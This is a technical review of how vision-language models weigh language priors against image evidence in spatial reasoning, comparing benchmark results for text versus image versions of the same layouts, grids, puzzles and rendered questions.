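# Language Priors and Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models: When a Model Reads Spatial Structure from an Image and When It Supplies Its Own

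## Vision-language models, priors and visual grounding

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most VLMs combine a language model, trained on a very large amount of text, with a second network that processes images. A VLM's answer about where things are in a picture can come from the picture or from what the model learned in training about how kitchens, streets and floor plans are usually laid out. Researchers who study spatial reasoning in VLMs are largely trying to work out how much each source contributes.

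*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generated layouts of three connected rooms with twelve objects and presented the same layouts to models in two forms. In one, the model read short statements, for instance that a chair is front-left and near. In the other, it saw rendered views from inside the rooms, but never a drawn plan. The same script explored the rooms in both forms, so the model only had to work out the layout and answer questions about it. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 83.9% from the statements and 57.1% from the pictures. When it was given the correct map before the questions, its score rose to about 95% in both forms. Its errors therefore came mainly from turning observations into a map, and it made more of them with pictures.

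The statements and questions in that experiment use two kinds of spatial terms. Egocentric terms locate a thing from the viewer's standpoint. Zhang and colleagues split the 90 degrees in front of the viewer into five egocentric directions, from front-left to front-right. Allocentric terms locate a thing independently of the viewer, for example by compass direction, or from the standpoint of another object, as in "on the driver's left". Translating between the two requires knowing which way the viewer is facing. A lamp 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead is front-left for any viewer, but it is north-west of someone facing north and north-east of someone facing east. Everyday phrases often don't specify the frame of reference ("left of the car" could mean the viewer's left or the car's), so a model can perceive the scene correctly and still give the wrong answer because it used the wrong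 frame.

Models do not always answer spatial questions better from text than from images. *SVG Decomposition for Enhancing Large Multimodal Models Visualization Comprehension* (Lee and Sarvghad, 2025) tested three models on 75 architectural floor plans, both as images and as SVG code, a text format that lists a drawing's shapes and labels with their coordinates. On the simpler plans, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found a valid route between two rooms 74.1% of the time from the image and 63.9% from the code. The code is text, but the model still has to work out which rooms connect, whereas "the chair is front-left" states the spatial relation directly.

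The gap between solving a puzzle from an image and from text varies between VLMs. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, found that GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from 2026, solve boards of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban about as often from an image as from an equivalent text grid. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much smaller open model, solves far fewer from the image than from the text grid.

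### From pixels to an answer

In most current VLMs, an image passes through a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes this template.

1. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches.
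2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures what the patch shows and something of its surroundings. Most encoders learned to do this by matching images to captions.
3. The connector, often a small neural network, projects each of these vectors into the space of vectors that the language model uses for words. The results are the visual tokens. Some connectors also merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence. Google's Gemma 3, for example, keeps 256 visual tokens.
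4. The language model reads the visual tokens together with the words of the question, passes everything through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, write the whole model as a chain of functions:

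F = f_h ∘ f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1 ∘ f_0

The chain runs from right to left. f_0 covers the first three steps (and the lookup of vectors for the words), f_1 to f_L are the layers of the language model, and f_h computes the final probabilities. The output is F(x_v, x_t) with an image x_v and a question x_t, and F(∅, x_t) without the image. Comparing the two is the simplest way to see what the image contributes.

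Some models don't follow this template. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, compare eleven open models that take in images in eight different ways. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and works from raw image patches. Emu3 turns the image into codes in the same vocabulary as its words. Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the visual vectors out of the text sequence, and its layers access them separately.

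The template makes position less explicit than written text does. If a model arranges 576 visual tokens row by row, the patch to the right of a given patch comes next in the sequence, and the patch directly below it comes 24 places later. Models add position signals to each token, but no token is equivalent to a written coordinate such as "row 3, column 5", so the language model has to learn to work out the row and column.

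The model also learns about images late. In the training recipe from *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the language model first trains on text alone, by default 30 billion tokens. The connector then trains on one million captioned images while the rest of the model stays frozen, and a final round uses 3.5 million instruction examples, about 1.5 million of which contain no image. Before it processes any images, the model has therefore been trained on a lot of text about where cups, beds and doors tend to be. Han and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a visual prior and show that it makes the later visual training more effective. They do not mean a prior in the statistical sense, but the next step uses that sense for bookkeeping.

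### Weighing the picture against the expectation

The language-side prior is what a model expects, from its text training and the wording of the question, before it takes the image into account. Long and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a banana that is green in the picture. The expectation is sensible, since most bananas are yellow, and it is the best guide available when a photograph is too blurry to show the color. It does harm when it overrides what the image shows.

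A model projects spatial structure when it reports structure that comes from the prior. It recovers structure when the image determines what it reports, so that the answer changes when the image does. Most answers probably involve some of both, which makes the distinction a question of weighting. Let S be the spatial structure, I the image and q the question. Bayes' rule then gives

P(S | I, q) ∝ P(I | S) × P(S | q)

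The last term is the prior, meaning how likely the structure is given the question alone. The term before it is the evidence, meaning how likely this image would be if the structure were real. (The formula assumes that the wording of the question does not affect what the image looks like.)

Suppose a model has to say where a cup is, and its prior gives a probability of 0.9 to "on the table" and 0.1 to "under the table". The picture shows the cup under the table, and the visual evidence favours "under" by 5 to 1. The prior odds of 9 to 1 for "on" become 9 to 5, so "on" still has a probability of 9/14, or 0.64. A model that gives its most likely answer will say "on", and a reader who sees only that answer can't tell that the picture lowered the probability from 0.9. The answer changes to "under" when the evidence exceeds 9 to 1. With evidence of 20 to 1, for example, the odds become 9 to 20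 and the probability of "on" drops to 0.31.

Two recent papers test whether models behave roughly like this. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models an image and a written passage that supported different answers, and damaged each by varying amounts. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication above into a sum, and they predicted a model's preference as

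preference = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

where π_0 is the prior, e_T and e_V are the evidence from text and image, and the two β terms are weights fitted for each model and dataset. The formula accounted for 69 to 86% of the variation in preferences on combinations of damage that they had not used for fitting. Vankadaru and DuTell looked at images that contradict the prior, with no passage involved. There too the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior added up in the expected way, but together they explained only 3 to 10% of the differences between cases (measured as held-out deviance). Part of the contrast probably comes from the measurements. Barua and colleagues measured how far each image on its own moved each model, while Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur or noise, which is the same number for an easy image and a hard one.

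The formula describes behaviour and does not imply that a VLM stores probabilities for cups and tables and multiplies them. Barua and colleagues say explicitly that they do not take the models to be optimal. The formula also cannot identify causes. In the cup example, if the evidence for "under" is 20 to 1 and a model gives the image half its proper weight, the evidence counts as only about 4.5 to 1, because halving the weight in logarithms means taking a square root. The probability of "on" is then 0.67. A second model that gives the image its proper weight, but whose encoder provides evidence of only 4.5 to 1, would give exactly the same answers. Telling the two models apart requires measurements from inside them.

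In this report, visual grounding means that an answer depends on the relevant content of the image. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit use the term more narrowly, for the ability to locate the object or region that a phrase describes, for example by drawing a box around it. A model can have one without the other, since it might box a cup correctly and still wrongly answer that it is "on the table". Philosophers also use "grounding" for the broader question of whether a system's words connect to the world at all.

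### Five accounts of the gap

Five explanations are in play for why a VLM does worse with a picture than with a description.

Two of these accounts concern how visual information travels through the model. On the encoding-loss account, spatial information never gets from the image into the model's vectors, because the encoder fails to capture it or the connector merges it away. On the unused-information account, the information is in the vectors but does not reach the answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) examines this by asking ten open models which quarter of an image an object is in, then intervening on the internal direction that represents position to see whether the answer changes.

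The prior-override account also assumes that the model has the visual information, but holds that the model fails because its expectation determines the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell illustrate this with a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model that expects a parrot may report one.

The format account attributes failures to how the content is presented, or to how much step-by-step reasoning the presentation triggers, rather than to vision itself. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) tests this by adding axis labels and cell coordinates to images of a planning puzzle without changing the puzzle.

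On the benchmark-artefact account, the test is at fault. Some questions can be guessed without the image, so *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares four versions of its questions that differ in what the question-writing model was given (for one version, the image alone). Some text versions also state what a model would otherwise have to perceive in the image. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tests spatial intelligence from textual descriptions only. The same objection applies to the room experiment, because "front-left and near" is the conclusion a viewer would have to draw from the picture.

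The accounts predict different results in four kinds of experiment. The last column refers to probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether the vectors carry particular information.

| Account | Image removed | Image altered | Image redrawn with labels | Vectors probed for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding loss | Score on fine spatial questions barely drops | Answer misses the change | Score rises, if the labels survive encoding | Probe fails |
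| Unused information | Score barely drops | Answer stays put although the vectors change | Score may rise, since reading a label is another route to the answer | Probe succeeds even where the answer is wrong |
| Prior override | Model gives the same, typical answer as before | Errors go to the usual answer, mainly where the change contradicts it | Little change while the expectation is strong | Probe succeeds even where the answer follows the prior |
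| Format | Score drops sharply | Answer follows the change, with scattered errors | Gap to text shrinks or closes | No firm expectation |
| Benchmark artefact | Score stays well above chance | Score drops on questions that were guessable | Little change, unless the text version also states less | No firm expectation |

No single test distinguishes these explanations. Removing the image does little to separate encoding loss, unused information and prior override, because the image was not determining the answer in any of the three. Adding labels also gives ambiguous results, as *Lost in the Grid* shows for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the board raised the model's accuracy at locating a cell from 23.3% to 75.4%, which seems to support the format account. But training only the vision encoder and connector, with the language model frozen, raised it to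 90.8% on boards without the numbers, which suggests encoding loss. Both results fit a model that cannot count rows and columns from pixels. The training result does not show whether the position was missing from the image vectors or present in a form the language model could not use.

More than one account can also be true, for different models or for different questions to the same model. A model might lose the exact column of a chess piece when it encodes the image, and answer "parrot" to another question because of its language prior.

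### Three things that go by the name of asymmetry

The modality gap is the difference in a model's accuracy when the same content and question are given as text and as an image. The difference between GPT-5.2's two scores on the room layouts is an example.

Direction-asymmetric benchmarks compare how well a model chooses between two captions for one photograph, such as one of a cup under a table, with how well it chooses between two photographs for one caption. Both tasks include images and text, and a guess is right half the time in each, so swapping words for pictures cannot by itself explain a difference in scores. One plausible source is the language prior, since a model choosing between two captions can favour the one that sounds more natural. This does not help it choose between two photographs, where it has to compare two sets of visual tokens.

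Models can be worse at building a layout than at reading one even when no images are involved. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with text-only input and layouts drawn in keyboard characters. The models were 13 to 27 points more accurate at describing a finished layout than at drawing one from a description. GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 72.5% at describing and 53.6% at drawing. The scoring probably accounts for some of the gap, since a model can choose which relations to mention when describing a layout but must satisfy every relation in the description when drawing one. But the gap cannot come from a vision encoder, because none was used. In the room experiment, GPT-5.2 had to build a map from a series of partial observations in both forms, so its lower score with pictures combines any difficulty in seeing with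 any difficulty in building.

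## The same layout given as text and as an image

Researchers can measure how much worse a model does when a layout is given as an image instead of text by asking the same questions about both versions and comparing the scores. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) does this with a benchmark called SpatialEval. Each of its four tasks has a text version that contains everything a person would need to answer.

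- Spatial-Map is a drawn map of shops with made-up names. The text version lists pairwise relations, for instance that one shop is southeast of another. The model has to give the relation between two shops or count the shops that meet some spatial condition.
- Maze-Nav is a maze of coloured blocks with the route in blue. The text version draws the same maze in keyboard characters. The model counts the turns along the route, or judges whether the exit is directly below the start.
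- Spatial-Grid is a five-by-five grid of animal pictures, and its text version is a table of animal names. A typical question is how many cells contain a rabbit.
- Spatial-Real uses photographs, each with a caption that averages more than 1,000 words.

The question always came as text. The layout came as text only, as an image only, or as both.

Most open models of the time could barely do these tasks. On the maps and mazes only a few beat guessing by a notable margin, so the animal grid is the most informative task. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a VLM from early 2024, scored 73.1% there from the table of names and 47.1% from the picture. With both it scored 58.8%. The picture therefore made the model worse even when it already had a complete description. (Mistral-7B, the language model inside it, scored 62.1% from the table, so the visual training seems to have helped with text and not with pictures.)

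Wang, Ming and colleagues then kept the text in place and changed only the picture. They removed it, replaced it with random noise, or swapped in the picture of a different grid that contradicted the text. These are the scores on the animal grid, in percent:

| Model, with the full text in every case | Matching image | No image | Noise | Contradicting image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 73.1 | 61.5 | 41.6 |
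| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 47.8 | 58.1 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 39.0 | 59.1 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Bunny-Phi-2-EVA | 40.1 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 30.1 |

They conclude that models rely less on the image when the text is sufficient. The last column supports only a weak version of that claim, because a picture that contradicted the text lowered LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B's score by 17 points, so the model was still using the picture. On the mazes, a contradicting picture changed no score by more than 4 points, but those scores were so close to guessing that they had little room to fall.

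The larger proprietary models did much better, but their lowest scores still came from pictures alone. Adding the table to the picture raised GPT-4V's score on the animal grid by 25.6 points, and GPT-4o reached 98.9% with both. These models did better with text alone on some tasks and with text and picture together on others.

### Three rooms, described and rendered

The most detailed comparison is the room experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They generated 100 scenes, with four objects in each 6-by-6-square room. They asked three questions per scene for each of nine tasks, for a total of 2,700 questions about the text versions and 2,700 about the images. The models had to write out their answers because multiple-choice options can give information away.

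The statements in the text setting also give the direction an object faces, where that is clear. They describe distance in coarse ranges, with "near" covering up to 2 grid units, "mid" 2 to 4, and "slightly far" 4 to 8. In the image setting, each observation is a rendered view of 384 by 384 pixels. The models also received two reference pictures, one for calibrating distances and angles and one showing the objects with their names and fronts.

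In the main comparison the models did not choose where to look. A script explored the rooms and the model read the resulting log. The scores are averages over the nine tasks, in percent, and all the models date from late 2025:

| Model | Text, thorough script | Text, short script | Images, short script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 86.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | not reported | 43.1 |
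| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 45.6 | not reported | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.4 | not reported | 16.7 |

Zhang and colleagues base their main result on the first and third columns, which differ in the script used as well as the type of input. The short script turns a full circle at the starting point and again in every room, and finishes in about nine steps. The thorough script tracks every position each object could still occupy, given what it has observed, and keeps moving to the viewpoint that would rule out the most positions. Zhang and colleagues wrote the thorough script for the text setting because "near" and "front-left" leave many positions open, while a picture shows distance directly.

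The second and third columns use the same script, so comparing them is fairer. In that comparison, GPT-5.2's gap shrinks from 33 points to 27, while Gemini 3 Pro's stays at 26. GLM-4.6V has a smaller gap, but only because it also does badly with text.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for the two best models with two rooms and with four, again using the thorough script for text and the short one for images. With two rooms, GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% from text and 59.3% from images. With four, it scored 86.5% and 52.6%. Both scores fell as the scenes grew, but the gap stayed between 33 and 34 points. Gemini 3 Pro's gap narrowed slightly, from 28 points to 25. If the models had struggled mainly with combining views, the gap should have grown with the number of rooms, so these results suggest that most of the loss happens within each view. Higher-resolution images did not improve scores, which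 counts against the simplest form of the encoding-loss account, that the images were too small to show the necessary detail.

People did better with images than with text, the opposite of the models. Zhang and colleagues had three people explore five scenes in text and five in images, choosing for themselves where to look. They scored 86.7% from text and 96.4% from images. When models chose where to look, GPT-5.2 scored 72.0% from text and 46.0% from images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.5% and 57.3%. Much of the human difference came from the task of giving coordinates for every object, on which people scored 66.6% from text and 93.4% from images. With protractors and compasses, they reached 99.0% in both settings. Three people are too few for a precise figure, but their scores show that the images contain the information needed to answer the questions.

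### Which way the objects face

The gap between text and image scores varies a lot across the nine tasks. In one task, the model imagines standing at an object, facing the way it faces, and describes where another object is. GPT-5.2 scored 88.2% on this from text and 35.0% from images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.7% and 36.3%. In another task, the model imagines turning in place at its starting point and lists the objects in the order they would come into view. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% from text and 83.3% from images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.3% and 85.3%. The turning task requires knowing the directions of objects but not which way they face. These text scores come from the thorough script, so the true gaps may be a little smaller, but that can't explain such a large difference between the tasks.

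To see where the errors arise, Zhang and colleagues asked the two best models at every step to write down a map with the position and facing of each object seen so far. They also asked for a separate map of the current view. They call this probing, but it is a request to the model and has nothing to do with classifiers trained on internal vectors. The scores, in percent, were:

| What the map contains | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
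|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing, when an object first appears | 100 | 33.5 | 99.9 | 43.8 |
| Position, when an object first appears | 86.8 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 |
| Facing, in the final map | 91.0 | 20.2 | 92.5 | 32.2 |
| Position, in the final map | 75.1 | 42.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 |

Objects face one of four ways, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.2 was only a little better than that when it first saw an object, and slightly worse by the end. The score for position in the final map is

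(K / N) × e^(−RMSE / L)

where K is the number of objects on the model's map, N is the number in the scene, RMSE is the typical distance between the mapped and true positions, and L is the typical distance of the objects from the origin. For a complete map, GPT-5.2's 75.1% from text corresponds to an error of about 0.29 L. Its 42.0% from images corresponds to about 0.87 L, which is nearly as large as the layout itself.

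The models were much better at reading positions from a single view than at keeping them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to instability, meaning that a model writes down a correct position and later replaces it with a wrong one. Some of the decline probably also comes from errors in the model's estimate of its own position, which carry over to every object it then adds to the overall map. GPT-5.2 scored 64.7% on its own position from images, compared with 86.7% from text, although it nearly always identified its facing direction correctly.

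The written maps are an imperfect record of what the models had inferred about the layout. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to write a map before answering, their scores fell slightly. But map quality correlated with accuracy on the tasks, at 0.57 and 0.65 for images and 0.42 and 0.47 for text.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both rose to about 95% when given the true map. This result can't show what went wrong with the images, because the true map is text that states which way every object faces.

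In a last experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the model had finished exploring, then had it explore again and report what had changed. From text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 98% or better. From images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% on moved objects and 14.3% on turned objects, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% and 23.9%. Both models also kept exploring for several steps after seeing the last changed object.

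Zhang and colleagues use the term belief inertia for a model's tendency to stay near its old answer. For position, they measure it as

s = cos θ × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Two arrows start at the object's true new position, one pointing to the model's old answer and the other to its new answer. θ is the angle between them, d is the distance between the two answers, and σ is the model's usual error on objects that have not moved. Suppose an object has moved 4 squares east, the model's old answer was correct, and σ is 2. If the model now places the object 1 square east of its old position, both arrows point west and s is 0.88. If the model places it 1 square north of its true new position, the arrows are at right angles and s is 0.

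Average inertia for position was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 14.4% for Gemini 3 Pro with images, compared with 12.5% and 5.7% with text. For facing, inertia is how often the model repeated its old answer about an object that had turned. With images, GPT-5.2 did so 68.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 51.1%, while with text both did so less than 8% of the time.

This looks like the prior-override account, except that the model's earlier answer takes the place of an expectation from its training. The evidence is weaker for facing direction, because a model that can barely tell which way an object faces may just repeat a wrong guess.

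## The same content drawn in different ways

The room experiment and SpatialEval both compared a picture with a text that stated some of what the picture only showed. Other researchers have used only images and drawn the same content in different ways. Differences in scores then can't come from comparing text with images, although a vision encoder may still process one kind of drawing better than another.

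### Typed symbols and filled squares

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, drew fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, with between 24 and 94 of the 225 cells filled. Each grid was shown in two images, one of typed characters (a full stop for an empty cell and a hash sign for a filled one) and one of black squares on white, without gridlines. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out the grids from the images without running code.

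The share of cells a model gets right is a poor measure here because most cells are empty. On average 60 of the 225 were filled, so a model that returned a blank grid would get about 73% of the cells right. Levental therefore relies mainly on F1, which ignores correctly identified empty cells. It combines precision, the share of the cells a model marked as filled that really are filled, with recall, the share of the filled cells that the model found:

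F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the squares, Gemini had a precision of 50.8% and a recall of 20.0%, which gives an F1 of 28.7%. The full results, in percent, were:

| Model | Typed symbols, cells right | Typed symbols, F1 | Filled squares, cells right | Filled squares, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 65.9 | 39.2 |
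| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 28.7 |

F1 was 34 to 54 points lower for the squares, whose scores were close to chance. A model that placed the right number of filled cells at random would get an F1 of roughly 27 to 30%, and one that marked every cell as filled would get about 42%.

The models showed some ability to locate squares that the averages don't reflect. On the five sparsest grids, Gemini averaged 68.0% from the squares, compared with 44.3% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for Claude. On fuller grids, Gemini returned the same L-shaped pattern each time, regardless of the input. Claude marked too few cells, about 45 on average. ChatGPT marked too many on the fullest grids and often produced rows of 16 or 17 characters.

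Each model copied each set of grids once, through its public web interface, which may resize images. The 3,375 cells are far from independent, because one extra character early in a row shifts everything after it, so the effective sample size is closer to fifteen. A gap this large, in the same direction for all three models, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models could be. Gemini's results varied from run to run, and Levental reports the better of its two runs.

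Levental then drew three of the grids in two intermediate ways. One used typed characters that look like squares. The other kept the drawn squares and printed a small 1 in each filled cell and a 0 in each empty one. These are the F1 scores in percent, averaged over the three grids (the first and last columns come from approximate figures):

| Model | Full stops and hash signs | Drawn squares with 0s and 1s | Typed square characters | Plain drawn squares |
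|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 83 | 70 | 32 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 85 | 53 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83 | 90 | 71 | 31 |

The labels brought Claude and Gemini back to about the scores they had with typed symbols. They also raised ChatGPT's score on all three grids, though by much less, even though Levental describes them as harming ChatGPT.

Levental concludes that the models behave as if they had two routes for visual information, an accurate one for recognisable characters and a vaguer one for everything else. Part of the gap could have a simpler explanation. In the typed versions, every cell has its own mark, even when it is empty, so a model can copy the image line by line like a page of text. With plain squares, neighbouring filled cells merge into one black block, and the model has to work out how many cells wide the block is. Merging does not seem to be the whole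 problem, though, because adding gridlines raised Claude's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%.

### Labels on a puzzle board

*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* uses puzzles from SPaRC. Each puzzle is a small board with symbols in its cells. The model has to draw a line from a start point to an exit. The line can't cross itself and must follow the rules set by the symbols. For example, it must separate stones of different colours. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini originally solved 15.8% of SPaRC puzzles from text and 5.6% from images.

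On the picture of each puzzle, the researchers marked the start and exit with letters, printed row and column numbers along the edges, or did both. A further version had coordinates printed in every cell, and the last one also replaced the symbols with words, so that a drawn star became "star". They tested seven open models on 500 puzzles. Three of the seven solved almost nothing in any version. These are the shares of puzzles that the other four solved, in percent:

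| Model | Original picture | Start and exit marked | Edge numbers | Both | Coordinates in cells | Symbols as words too | Text version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.4 | 32.6 | 16.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.2 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 16.6 |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |

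For Qwen 3.5 397B, marking the start and exit added 18.2 points and adding edge numbers added 2.4, but doing both added 31.4. The two changes probably reinforce each other because a puzzle counts as solved only if the whole path is right, so identifying the start circle doesn't help much if the model then gives the wrong coordinates for it. Averaged over all seven models, 11.8% of the paths drawn from the original picture joined the right two points, compared with about 90% when the cells contained coordinates.

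Replacing the symbols with words made no clear difference once the coordinates were included. It changed no model's score by more than 2.4 points, and the confidence intervals for most scores above 20% are about 4 points either way. So most of the models' gains came from knowing where things were. But they also had trouble recognising parts of the original board. Qwen 3.5 397B identified 48% of exits and 21% of gaps (places where the line may not pass), and labelled most of the others as ordinary path.

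Adding edge numbers also meant adding grid lines and a margin to hold the numbers, so the researchers tested the three separately. Grid lines alone added 0.2 to 2.6 points for the three strongest models. Grid lines with an empty margin lowered every score, with Qwen 3.5 397B falling from 14.4% to 4.4%. The models seem to have counted the blank strip, which a person would hardly notice, as part of the board. With the empty margin, 17 to 46% of the start and exit points they gave were one cell off, compared with 4 to 5% when numbers filled the margin.

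Lower contrast and lower resolution barely affected scores when the coordinates were visible. Rotating the board hurt more, lowering Qwen 3.5 397B's score by 9.0 points even with the coordinates visible.

For the four models in the table, the best labelled picture beat the text version by between 4.4 and 10.4 points, so the gap on the original boards can't be a general penalty for using images. The text version may be harder because it flattens a two-dimensional board into a sequence of characters, which the model has to put back together. But the labels also supply part of the answer, since the model has to give its path as coordinates and can read them off the cells. The researchers acknowledge that the gains are partly by construction. They found that the models can plan a path once they know where things are, but often can't get those positions from the drawing alone.

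The same aids affected what the models could learn. The researchers trained two small Qwen3-VL models by reinforcement learning, rewarding valid paths. Both ended at or below 1% when trained on the original pictures, but training on the fully labelled pictures raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 1.2% to 5.8%.

### Words turned into pixels

A written question can also be turned into an image by printing it on a white background. The content stays the same, and the model only has to read it. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,500 questions and more than 30 models. Some of the questions refer to a separate picture, which the models received whether the question came as text or as an image.

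Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 81.9% on questions given as text and 80.3% on the same questions given as images of text. GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. Model size did not predict the drop: InternVL3.5 with 241 billion parameters lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3. Very small type and a handwriting font lowered scores further. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to weak text recognition. Of two models they examined closely, the one that recognized text more accurately also had the smaller gap.

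Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, reached a different conclusion. They tested seven models on school maths, science and general knowledge questions, and some lost very little accuracy when the questions were shown as images. GPT-5.2 dropped from 92.3% to 90.9% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In *VISTA-Bench*, the same model lost 13 points on the 500 general knowledge questions that need no picture. Those questions also appear to come from MMLU, so most of the difference between the two results must come from the choice of questions, the rendering or the model's settings. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could shift a model's accuracy by as much as 38 points.

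Accuracy fell most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of them from text and 30.7% from an image of the text. It could read the problems, since it solved 94.8% when it transcribed the image before answering from the transcription. When it answered directly from the image, its replies averaged 32 characters, too short to work through several steps of arithmetic, compared with 617 characters when the problem came as text.

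The placement of the instruction also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95.1% of the problems as text and 94.9% when the whole prompt was an image, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem was an image. The drop can't be a reading failure, since the model read the same problems correctly when the instruction was in the image too.

Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 wrong answers. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text, while the shares of reasoning and factual recall errors hardly changed. Because these are shares of errors, not error rates, they don't show that image input had no effect on reasoning, but they fit with models skipping intermediate steps.

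To test that explanation, they trained the models to write out their working for images too. The method, self-distillation, takes a model's own answers as the training material:

1. The model solves problems given as text and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers keep only the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. They pair each solution with an image of its problem.
4. They train the model to produce that solution from the image, with the vision encoder frozen.

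After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.7% of the problems from images and 94.1% from text. Training with the encoder frozen was enough, so the words must already have been available in the image vectors, which counts against the encoding-loss account for printed text. However, training only the encoder also raised the score on images to 85.3%, so improving the score by training one part of a model doesn't show that the fault was there.

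The benefits of training can carry over to other tests. After training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B's score on images of MMLU questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU itself narrowed the gap between its text and image scores on that test from 7.4 points to 0.5, but mostly because its text score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, measured the reading and reasoning parts of the loss separately, using 500 maths problems. Alongside text and image, they had a third condition in which the model transcribed the image and then solved the problem from the transcription. The gap then splits into two terms:

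acc_text − acc_image = (acc_text − acc_transcribed) + (acc_transcribed − acc_image)

The first term is the accuracy the model loses by misreading the image, and the second is the accuracy it loses by reasoning directly from the image instead of from its own transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.53% from text, 76.40% from its transcription and 70.87% from the image. The terms are therefore −0.87 and 5.53 points, so the model lost no accuracy by misreading. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model, the second term was 13 points.

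Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92.36% of the image problems it got wrong. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly. It got 27.5% of those 484 wrong, only about 3 points more than its error rate on text. It misread only 16 problems, but got 11 of them wrong. Many of the errors after a correct transcription were on problems the model would probably have failed as text too.

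Their training method, TIGER, collects problems that a model solves as text but fails as images, then trains the model on the images with reinforcement learning. Although it uses only images of text, it also improved performance on geometric diagrams, charts and spatial questions about indoor scenes. Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VisTIRA*, took a more direct approach to maths problems by giving the model a transcription from separate text-recognition software along with the image. The transcription helped smaller models most.

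Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to short answers, but Lau and colleagues tested answer length as an explanation for their own results and ruled it out. The kind of problem may matter, since leaving out all the working greatly lowers accuracy on GSM8K, while the gaps in the maths test were much smaller. Newer models still have a gap, and it grows with difficulty. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 95.9% to 93.8% on the maths problems and from 82.0% to 77.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemma 4 31B lost 2.7 points on the maths problems and 10.1 on GPQA Diamond.

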